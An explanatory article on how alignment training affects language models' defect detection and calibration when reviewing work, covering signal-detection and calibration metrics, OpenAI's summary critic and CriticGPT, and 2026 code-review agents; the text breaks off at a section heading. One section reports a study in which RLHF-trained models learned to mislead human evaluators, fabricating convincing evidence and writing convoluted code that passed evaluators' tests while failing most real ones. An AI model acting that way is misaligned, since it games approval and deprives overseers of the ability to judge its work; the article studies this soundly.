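# How alignment training affects error detection and confidence when language models review work

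## What good reviewing is and how it is measured

Reviewing a piece of work means checking it for defects before anyone relies on it. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of reviewing. They comment on proposed software changes, grade answers and summaries written by other models, and check their own drafts. Often nobody checks the work again. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gathered 518,000 software changes that an AI tool had reviewed and the project had then accepted. In more than half of them, no human commented or made an edit after the tool's review.

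After a language model's initial training on text, developers train it further before release, partly to add skills and partly to make it act on human preferences and on stated values such as honesty. The second part is called alignment training. It could plausibly make models better reviewers, since an honest model should point out flaws. It could also make them worse, since a model that learned from human approval may go easy on the work and sound surer than it should. Testing which is true first requires defining what a good reviewer does, which a single score can't capture.

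### Noticing, reporting and saying how sure

A reviewer can let a bug through in different ways. It may not detect the bug, it may detect the bug but judge it not worth mentioning, or it may mention the bug so tentatively that the programmer ignores it. Training can change any one of these without much effect on the others.

Researchers can measure the gap between noticing and reporting, at least in models whose internals are open to inspection. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activations, told the two apart almost perfectly on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and for some kinds of text, several models scored human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. This may not count as noticing, because classifiers that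 only counted words did as well as the probes. Still, the information was inside the models and did not reach their answers. Where there is an independent record of what a model noticed, such as its written reasoning, researchers can calculate its reporting rate, which is the share of the defects it noticed that it mentions to the user.

A reviewer's flagging threshold is how much suspicion it needs before it reports a defect. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, moved a similar threshold through training alone. Their models had to decide whether a situation called for using a tool, a yes-or-no decision like whether to flag a patch. The researchers nudged a model's internal activations toward "yes" and then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the nudged model. All four models trained this way shifted toward using the tool, three of them clearly, but their ability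 to tell warranted tool use from unwarranted did not change significantly. Training the same models on correct answers improved that ability and also moved the threshold.

A threshold can also move without any training. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models judged short Python and Java programs. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 10.6% to 16.0%, while the share of buggy programs they accepted barely changed (1.0% to 0.8%). Two studies that word the request differently may therefore get different results for reasons unrelated to a model's training.

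### The stages of post-training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model whose developers published every step. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then "midtrained" it on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then did a shorter run on long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant.

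Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last. The model makes its own attempts, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. GRPO is a common algorithm for this. Instead of DPO, some developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the language model against its scores. The order also varies. According to Laubrock, the developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ran reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage.

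Alignment training does not correspond exactly to any one of these training stages. The preference stage comes closest, but Ettinger and colleagues used theirs partly to extend the reasoning of their "Think" model, and the example answers in an SFT set teach a model how to behave as well as how to do tasks. So if a released model reviews better or worse than its base model, the difference reflects the combined effect of all the stages between them.

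Where developers published intermediate checkpoints, it is possible to see which stage of post-training caused a decline. On the textbook summaries, Laubrock measured the skill of Apertus at 0.43 before post-training, on a scale where 0 is guessing. It fell to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero through every later stage. Most of the other declines that Laubrock could trace also came at SFT, though one version of Olmo 3 got worse on short chat messages only at the preference stage. Comparing only the base and final models would have made it easy to blame preference training for the declines that came at SFT. Post-training also improved some results. Several base models did poorly at judging the truth of negated statements ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"), and post-training corrected their answers.

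A small part of the SFT data can be enough to improve or reverse a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts. The extra examples improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. A difference in reviewing before and after alignment training could therefore come from a few thousand examples that nobody thinks of as alignment.

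Comparing a base model with its released version does not fully isolate the effect of post-training. The base model may already have trained on similar data, as Olmo 3's did when its midtraining included instructions and worked reasoning. People also usually question a released model through a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which a base model does not use. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the template from that of post-training by testing six models in three conditions: base, post-trained without the template, and post-trained with it. On a multiple-choice exam, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The template widened the gap by another 2.7 points. Its effect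 was small here, but a study without the middle condition could not distinguish it from the effect of post-training.

The cleanest design trains one model in several ways on the same data, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) does with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Even that experiment started from a model that had already been post-trained.

### Skill and the flagging threshold

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers check the same 200 patches (proposed changes to a program), of which 80 contain a defect and 120 are sound. Reviewer A flags 60 of the defective patches and 18 of the sound ones. Reviewer B flags 72 of the defective patches and 42 of the sound ones.

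| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or recall (share of defective patches flagged) | 60/80 = 75% | 72/80 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate (share of sound patches flagged) | 18/120 = 15% | 42/120 = 35% |
| Precision (share of flags that are real defects) | 60/78 = 77% | 72/114 = 63% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 162/200 = 81% | 150/200 = 75% |
| d-prime | 1.71 | 1.67 |

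Reviewer B is better on detection, or recall, while reviewer A is better on precision. Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring precision alone rewards reviewers for saying little, and measuring recall alone rewards them for saying a lot. The usual compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.76 for A and 0.74 for B. These close scores are informative, but they don't show how differently the two reviewers behave.

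Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, pulls the behaviour apart. Suppose every patch arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts form a bell curve for sound patches and another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, for defective ones. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds its threshold. Then d-prime (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

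d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. The difference z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate) is 0.67 − (−1.04) = 1.71 for A and 1.28 − (−0.39) = 1.67 for B. The threshold is c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where a positive value means the reviewer leans towards not flagging. It is +0.18 for A and −0.45 for B.

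So B is no more skilled than A, and a developer who turned A into B could not claim to have improved the reviewer's skill. B flags more patches because it requires less evidence. If A lowered its threshold until it flagged 35% of the sound patches, by the same arithmetic it should catch about 91% of the defective ones. B's 12 extra catches come with 24 extra false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed bug would harm the project.

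A quick version of this test works for before-and-after comparisons, and *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) applies it to a different decision. If detections and false alarms rise together, the threshold has probably shifted. If false alarms rise while detections fall, the model has probably lost skill. Accuracy does not distinguish these cases. Dong and colleagues report two small models with nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called it even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time.

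The assumption that both bell curves have the same width is only approximate. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) examined how well three models' probabilities separated their right answers to trivia questions from their wrong ones. The two curves had different widths in all 42 conditions, and the difference was larger in the two post-trained models than in the base model. When the widths differ, moving the threshold alone changes the computed d′ somewhat. The gap between 1.71 and 1.67 therefore means nothing, and modest changes in d′ across post-training should be interpreted cautiously. If the reviewer gives each patch a graded score, it is safer to plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve.

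Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the incoming patches are defective. If A's rates stay the same but only 20 of the 200 patches are defective, A flags 15 of those and 27 sound ones, and its precision drops from 77% to 36%. The share of approved patches that are correct also depends on how many incoming patches are defective. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, calculated this share for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, which in their test accepted 47% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, 90.9% of the patches it accepts are correct, compared with 66.6% if half are wrong.

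### Whether confidence tracks being right

Suppose Reviewer A also attaches a confidence to each of its 200 verdicts, 162 of which are right (60 defective patches flagged and 102 sound ones passed). Of the 150 verdicts it gives at 95% confidence, 129 (86%) are right. Of the 50 it gives at 70% confidence, 33 (66%) are right. A calibrated reviewer would be right on 95% of the verdicts it gives at 95% confidence, so Reviewer A is overconfident. There are three common ways to measure this.

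Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b| = 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.078

ECE doesn't measure whether confidence helps distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. A reviewer that was right 81% of the time and gave every verdict 81% confidence would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to double-check. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If A had been right on 45 of its 70% verdicts, it would have been underconfident there and overconfident at 95%, for an ECE of 0.118. With all 200 verdicts in one bin, those errors would nearly cancel, and the ECE would be only 0.018.

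The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, with y = 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)² = (129 × 0.05² + 21 × 0.95² + 33 × 0.30² + 17 × 0.70²) / 200 = 0.153

A lower Brier score is better, and a reviewer gets its best expected score by giving its true chance of being right. The score doesn't show why a reviewer did badly, because it combines the overall level of confidence with how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. The reviewer that says 81% every time scores 0.154, almost the same as A, although A's confidence is too high but somewhat informative, while the other's is accurate on average but gives no information about which judgments are right.

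AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A's 162 right and 38 wrong verdicts form 162 × 38 = 6,156 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 129 × 17 = 2,193 of them, and 3,270 are ties, so AUROC = (2,193 + 1,635) / 6,156 = 0.62. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not on how high they are. If A's 95% ratings were all changed to 60% and its 70% ratings to 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.62, but A would be badly underconfident.

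Repairing calibration therefore need not make a reviewer safer to use. Suppose a team acts on A's 95% verdicts without checking and sends the rest to a person. Twenty-one wrong verdicts get through. Relabeling 95% as 86% and 70% as 66% reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.146, but if the team still trusts the upper group, the same 21 wrong verdicts get through. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested seven code models that predict defects and vulnerabilities. They found that standard recalibration often improved the calibration scores without consistently improving the choice of which predictions to accept and which to defer.

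Measures of discrimination can also rank the same models differently. Cacioli compares two models to show that ECE hides skill. Llama 3 has the better ECE (0.089 against 0.112 for Mistral), but Mistral has the higher d-prime-like score (1.97 against 1.39). However, Llama has the larger plain area under the curve (0.773 against 0.713), and Cacioli warns that Mistral's fitted score depends heavily on the binning. The general point about ECE still holds, but this pair of models is weak evidence for it.

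### Getting a confidence out of a model

All of this presupposes a number for each verdict, and researchers get one in several ways.

Researchers can read the probabilities of the model's output tokens. For a yes-or-no verdict, they compare the probability of "yes" with that of "no" at the point where the answer begins. The wording of the question affects the result. One base model in Laubrock's study preferred "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with the two options in one order and for none of them in the other, so Laubrock averaged over both orders. The method doesn't work for a free-form review comment, because the same finding can be worded in many ways and no single sequence's probability represents the claim.

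P(True) avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability that the model assigns to "true". For Reviewer A, the proposed answer would be "this patch is defective".

The remaining methods use only what a user can see. The model either states a percentage or picks from a verbal scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and spaced the steps evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" counted as 0.83. The researchers chose that spacing, and a model may not be right 83% of the time when it says "high". Real reviews convey confidence less formally, through hedges and silence. Code-review tools also convey it through severity labels, although these are meant to grade how bad a defect would be.

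The methods give different results for the same model. On the same exam questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.027 by P(True), 0.173 by stated percentages and 0.275 by the verbal scale. After post-training and with the chat template, the figures were 0.113, 0.414 and 0.451. Calibration got worse by all three methods, but a study that used P(True) before post-training and percentages after would have overstated the harm. It would have found an increase of 0.387, compared with 0.086 using P(True) both times and 0.241 using percentages both times. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked developers' public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

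### Where the defects come from

Detection and false-alarm rates need a list of the real defects, and the quality of that list limits everything above.

The simplest way to get code with known bugs is to insert them, as OpenAI did to train and test its code critic, CriticGPT. Whoever inserts a bug knows where it is and what it does, and can make as many as an experiment needs. But inserted bugs may not resemble the ones that programmers and coding agents leave by accident.

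Naturally occurring bugs avoid that problem but raise others. Shen and colleagues collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests, but most failed a stricter set. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the patches at three effort settings, and at every setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. In Farrag's study, by contrast, six models accepted about 1% of programs with planted bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5 was a reviewer in both studies. The difference can't be attributed entirely to whether the bugs were planted, because Farrag used short functions, while Shen and colleagues used changes to a large codebase, chosen because they had already passed one set of tests. Models may also remember fixes from public projects. Given only the issue text, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced every missing line of the official fix for 38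 of 67 issues, so it may sometimes have judged a patch against a fix it remembered.

The bugs that most clearly matter are those discovered after a merge and traced back from a crash report or a reverted change. But they are found late, and only when someone runs into them, so a patch with no complaints may still have bugs. Zhang and colleagues use a quicker signal from real projects, counting a review comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. This measures what developers chose to fix, so it misses valid comments they ignored for lack of time or interest.

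None of these sources gives a complete list of defects, and when a reviewer flags a real defect that the list omits, it is scored as a false alarm. If a recheck showed that 10 of A's 18 false alarms were real defects, there would be 90 defective patches, of which A flagged 70, and 110 sound ones, of which it flagged 8. With the same verdicts as before, A would now have a detection rate of 78%, a false alarm rate of 7%, a precision of 90%, and a d′ of 2.2 instead of 1.7. A would also look less overconfident, because 172 of its verdicts would now be right, and its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by 3 points instead of 8.

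Farrag ran into a similar problem. One benchmark's released checking code defined its tests but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed. After fixing such errors, Farrag looked for inputs on which supposedly correct programs fail, and found defects in 79 more programs. With those labels corrected, the rate at which the models rejected correct code fell from 16.0% to 5.9% under the longer prompt and from 10.6% to 3.7% under the shorter one. In 29 of 39 cases that the search newly confirmed, a model had already named the defect in its rejection. The lower rates probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Farrag searched mainly among the programs they had rejected. In the example, if 10 of the patches that A passed as sound are also defective, its detection rate is 70%, not 78%, and rechecking only the patches it flagged would not reveal the error. Shen and colleagues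 avoided this problem by rechecking all 90 of their labels. Eleven changed, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

Lists of issues that experts compile by hand are also incomplete. For 50 pull requests with 136 labelled issues, Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns that the list omitted but at least three independent families of tools had raised. Many were genuine bugs, such as an off-by-one error that ten tools had caught. Agreement among tools doesn't prove that a concern is valid, since the tools may share the same mistakes. An unmatched flag can also be a false alarm. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 flags on code that had passed its tests. Only two led to an input on which the code and the reference solution disagreed. Nine led to inputs on which they agreed, and nine gave no usable input.

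Researchers differ in how they treat reports that match no known defect, which makes their precision figures hard to compare. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts a correct report of an unplanted defect as a false positive. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) audits a sample of the unmatched reports from each system. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision figure because a comment outside the reference list may still be valid.

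## OpenAI's critic models for summaries and code

OpenAI trained models specifically to find flaws, first in summaries in 2022 and then in code in 2024. It used planted flaws to test the summary critic, and to both train and test the code critic. It trained the code critic with RLHF, which developers more often use to make an assistant generally helpful, so the second project comes close to testing whether training on human preferences can produce a better reviewer.

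### Training a model to criticise summaries

RLHF depends on people noticing what is wrong with a model's answers. If they keep missing the same kind of error, the model can learn to make it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether comments from a model would help people notice more errors.

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, the answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. Paid labelers wrote summaries, marked which of a model's summaries had flaws, described the flaws, and judged whether a model's own critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained a single model to reproduce all of this work, using only supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. They used the same model as summariser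 and critic so that neither would have information the other lacked.

To test the critic, OpenAI collected three summaries for each question. One came from the model, one from a person writing honestly, and one from the same person trying to hide a flaw. Some labelers looked for flaws unaided, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws and spent only a little longer. They found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for the unaided labelers.

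A labeler who sees eight critiques may accept some bad ones. The misleading summaries made it possible to check for this, because their writers knew what they had hidden. Unaided labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and labelers with critiques found it 45% of the time. The writers judged 73% of the unaided labelers' complaints valid, compared with 71% for labelers with critiques. Recall rose while precision stayed about the same, which suggests that the critiques did more than make labelers more willing to flag flaws. However, the extra flaws were mostly minor, and the most common complaint was that a summary had left something out.

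Saunders and colleagues also compared their critic with a more general assistant. They trained the assistant from the same pretrained model in the style of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. People found the specialised critic's comments helpful more often than the general model's, and human comments helpful more often than either model's. Still, the general model did surprisingly well given that it hadn't been trained on the task. The two models differed in training method and data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

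### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

The same model could also give a yes-or-no judgment on whether a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues used these judgments to test whether the model's critiques left out any information that the judgments reflected.

The researchers had the model write two summaries of the same text and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary for which the model assigned a lower probability to "yes, this has a flaw". In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. They then compared the quality of the summaries that each method kept.

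One measure was how often the chosen summary beat a random pick from the same pair, with ties counting half. Choosing at random scores 50%, and always choosing the better summary scores 75%. For example, if the yes-or-no judgments scored 62% and the critiques scored 57%, the gap between discriminating and critiquing would be 5 percentage points.

The gap was positive on summaries and did not shrink in larger models, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. It was also positive on a logic puzzle, but negative on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, meaning that the critiques were the better guide on those tasks. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) took the result on summaries to mean that models know about some problems "that they can't or don't articulate".

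That reading may be too strong. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose summaries tend to be weak, and predict a flaw without having located one, which would leave nothing for a critique to describe. The same doubt arose with Laubrock's probes. On the other hand, the real gap could also be larger than the measured one, because a person threw out invalid critiques in the critique method, while the yes-or-no method had no such filter.

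### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic of code from a GPT-4 model and called it CriticGPT. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserting a subtle bug. They described the bug as if they had just caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not enforce this strictly.
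2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor who had inserted the bug rated these critiques alongside their own description. They scored whether each critique mentioned the bug, whether it missed anything else serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings.
5. They trained the critic against the reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

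In one example, a contractor took a function that made *n* separate empty lists and changed it to return *n* references to one list. The new version looks fine when it runs, but editing any of the lists changes all of them.

Critics trained only on unaltered code, with no planted bugs, did far worse, at least according to GPT-4, which the researchers used to grade that experiment. The likely reason is that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of unaltered code was better, and they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. This suggests that human preferences improved the critic mainly because the raters already knew where the bug was, which is rarely true of the people whose preferences train ordinary assistants.

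But CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones.

### Trading thoroughness against invented bugs

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff after training with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search.

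A critique in their format quotes a piece of the code and comments on it, then quotes another piece, and so on. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to begin another quotation, and samples four more continuations from each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidates. The search picks the one that maximises

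reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

In an invented example, one candidate critique scores 1.0 and makes two comments, while another scores 0.4 and makes five. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. The modifier therefore acts much like a flagging threshold that the user can adjust without retraining the model. OpenAI's default setting produced about four comments per critique.

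Training was still necessary with the search. When the researchers applied the search to ChatGPT with the same reward model, its critiques became more thorough but never reached high precision.

### What CriticGPT caught

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs, which were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that a contractor had already noticed. They compared it with ChatGPT and with contractors from the pool that helped train both models. These contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and took about fifty minutes per review.

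ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. By a rough extrapolation, matching CriticGPT's detection of planted bugs through scale alone would have taken about 30 times the pretraining compute. The human baseline was not especially strong, because unaided contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant libraries. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely beat the models.

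On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These figures are preferences, not detection rates. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. CriticGPT still invented far more problems than people did.

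Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added any. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false claims, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing mistakes. Raters preferred these reviews to unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This is good evidence that the critic found errors people had missed, on material unlike most of its training data. But the two percentages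 are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the reviewer. About three-quarters of the flags also did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

Helping people notice more problems did not always help them reach the right verdict. In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions that were hard to tell apart, and a single critique usually failed to identify the error in the incorrect one.

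McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between discriminating and critiquing, training separate classifiers to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier therefore does not reliably measure everything a model could report. The researchers left further study of the gap to future work.

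None of this measured the critic's confidence. The contractors' form had no question about how sure a critique sounded, although in some of the published samples CriticGPT overstates how serious a problem is. The closest measure of confidence was the reward model's score. On the "flawless" data, starting with the highest-scoring critiques turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones, so the score gave some indication of which critiques were right.

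### Critique training against general RLHF

The main comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference between them. CriticGPT had trained on critiques and used the search procedure, while ChatGPT had trained with more data and compute. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT's smaller training budget and partly to caution, because it made fewer claims and a larger share of them were right.

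To separate these effects, OpenAI's researchers trained another model from the same starting checkpoint on a subset of ChatGPT's ordinary data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. They used the version of this model that caught the most planted bugs in validation, which should have given it an advantage. CriticGPT without search still had higher precision and higher recall on natural bugs. Training on critiques seems to have improved the model's skill at reviewing, and not just changed how readily it reports problems.

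This experiment is the cleanest evidence in either project, but its scope is narrow. Both models went through RLHF. For a similar amount of training, preferences about critiques produced a better code critic than preferences about general assistant answers. The comparison had no model without RLHF, so it doesn't show whether general RLHF had made the model better or worse at finding bugs.

Both test sets also consisted of code with known bugs. The researchers counted false claims in critiques of this code, which is similar to measuring precision, but they did not test how often the critic would reject correct code. A critic trained mostly on altered code might learn to report a bug every time, and these tests might not reveal it.

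### When RLHF makes the work harder to check

RLHF can also change the work that a reviewer has to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the output of small models before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

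The researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for code. A pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as two people agreed with each other. All the results below come from human evaluators.

| What the reward was based on | Wrong outputs that people approved | Share of all judgments that were wrong | Change in overall approval |
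|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Answers: general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Code: two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues count a wrong output that a person approves as a false positive, which a reviewer looking for defects would call a miss. People's detection rate fell from about 70% to 52% on code, and to roughly a third or less on answers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

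The results for code suggest that people did not become more lenient towards everything. RLHF barely changed how many programs were correct, yet approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistaken judgments by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the reward based on judgments of arguments, mistakes rose by much more than approvals did, which implies that people also rejected more of the correct answers and had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The results for general preferences look more like a mixture of lost skill and leniency.

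Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. These programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made their logic harder to follow. Evaluators therefore relied more on running examples, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program from after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading questions, the models became better at making up evidence that people believed.

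The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding human approval, or a proxy for it, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. RLVR with thorough tests would be closer to this control, while RLVR with only a few easy tests would be closer to the training that caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the size of the effect may not hold for current systems.

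These results support OpenAI's reason for building critics, but they don't show that critics solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tested people without AI assistance. The natural bugs used to test CriticGPT had all been caught by a person already, so they exclude the errors that people miss. The "flawless" training data is more relevant because a contractor had approved all of it and the critic still found errors in it.

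### From CriticGPT to deployed reviewers

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT saw short pieces of code in isolation. Its successor at OpenAI, trained as part of the Codex coding models, can search the whole project and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on review helps, though here too the training started from a fully post-trained model.

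The trade-off between thoroughness and false claims has also persisted. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the confidence at which a comment is worth posting:

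P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste two hours is worth reporting at any confidence above 15/130, or about 12%. Untidy code that would waste 10 minutes is worth mentioning only above 15/20, or 75%. A reviewer should therefore report serious bugs even on weak evidence, but report minor problems only when it is fairly sure. This works only if its confidence is calibrated. A reviewer that is right half the time when it estimates 80% would post many minor comments that aren't worth reading. Trębacz and colleagues say that letting the reviewer think for longer improved its calibration, but they give no figures.

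OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also warns training teams not to use the same model to supply rewards during training and to write reviews for people, because oversensitivity is acceptable only in the first role.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues did not think CriticGPT had improved bug detection enough to change the cyber-security landscape. That judgment is now clearly out of date. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone, and that Microsoft was struggling to fix the bugs as fast as the model found them. Elaborate methods may matter less with such models.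 Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, which rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect, and the simplest methods worked best.

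## Code-review agents of 2026

A code-review agent is a language model that can open a project's files, search its history and run commands before it comments on a change, none of which CriticGPT could do. Four studies from late 2026 measured how many defects such agents and similar model reviewers detect. Detection rates varied widely with where the defects came from, how many times the model reviewed the code and what counted as a detection.

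### Bugs that people found and fixed

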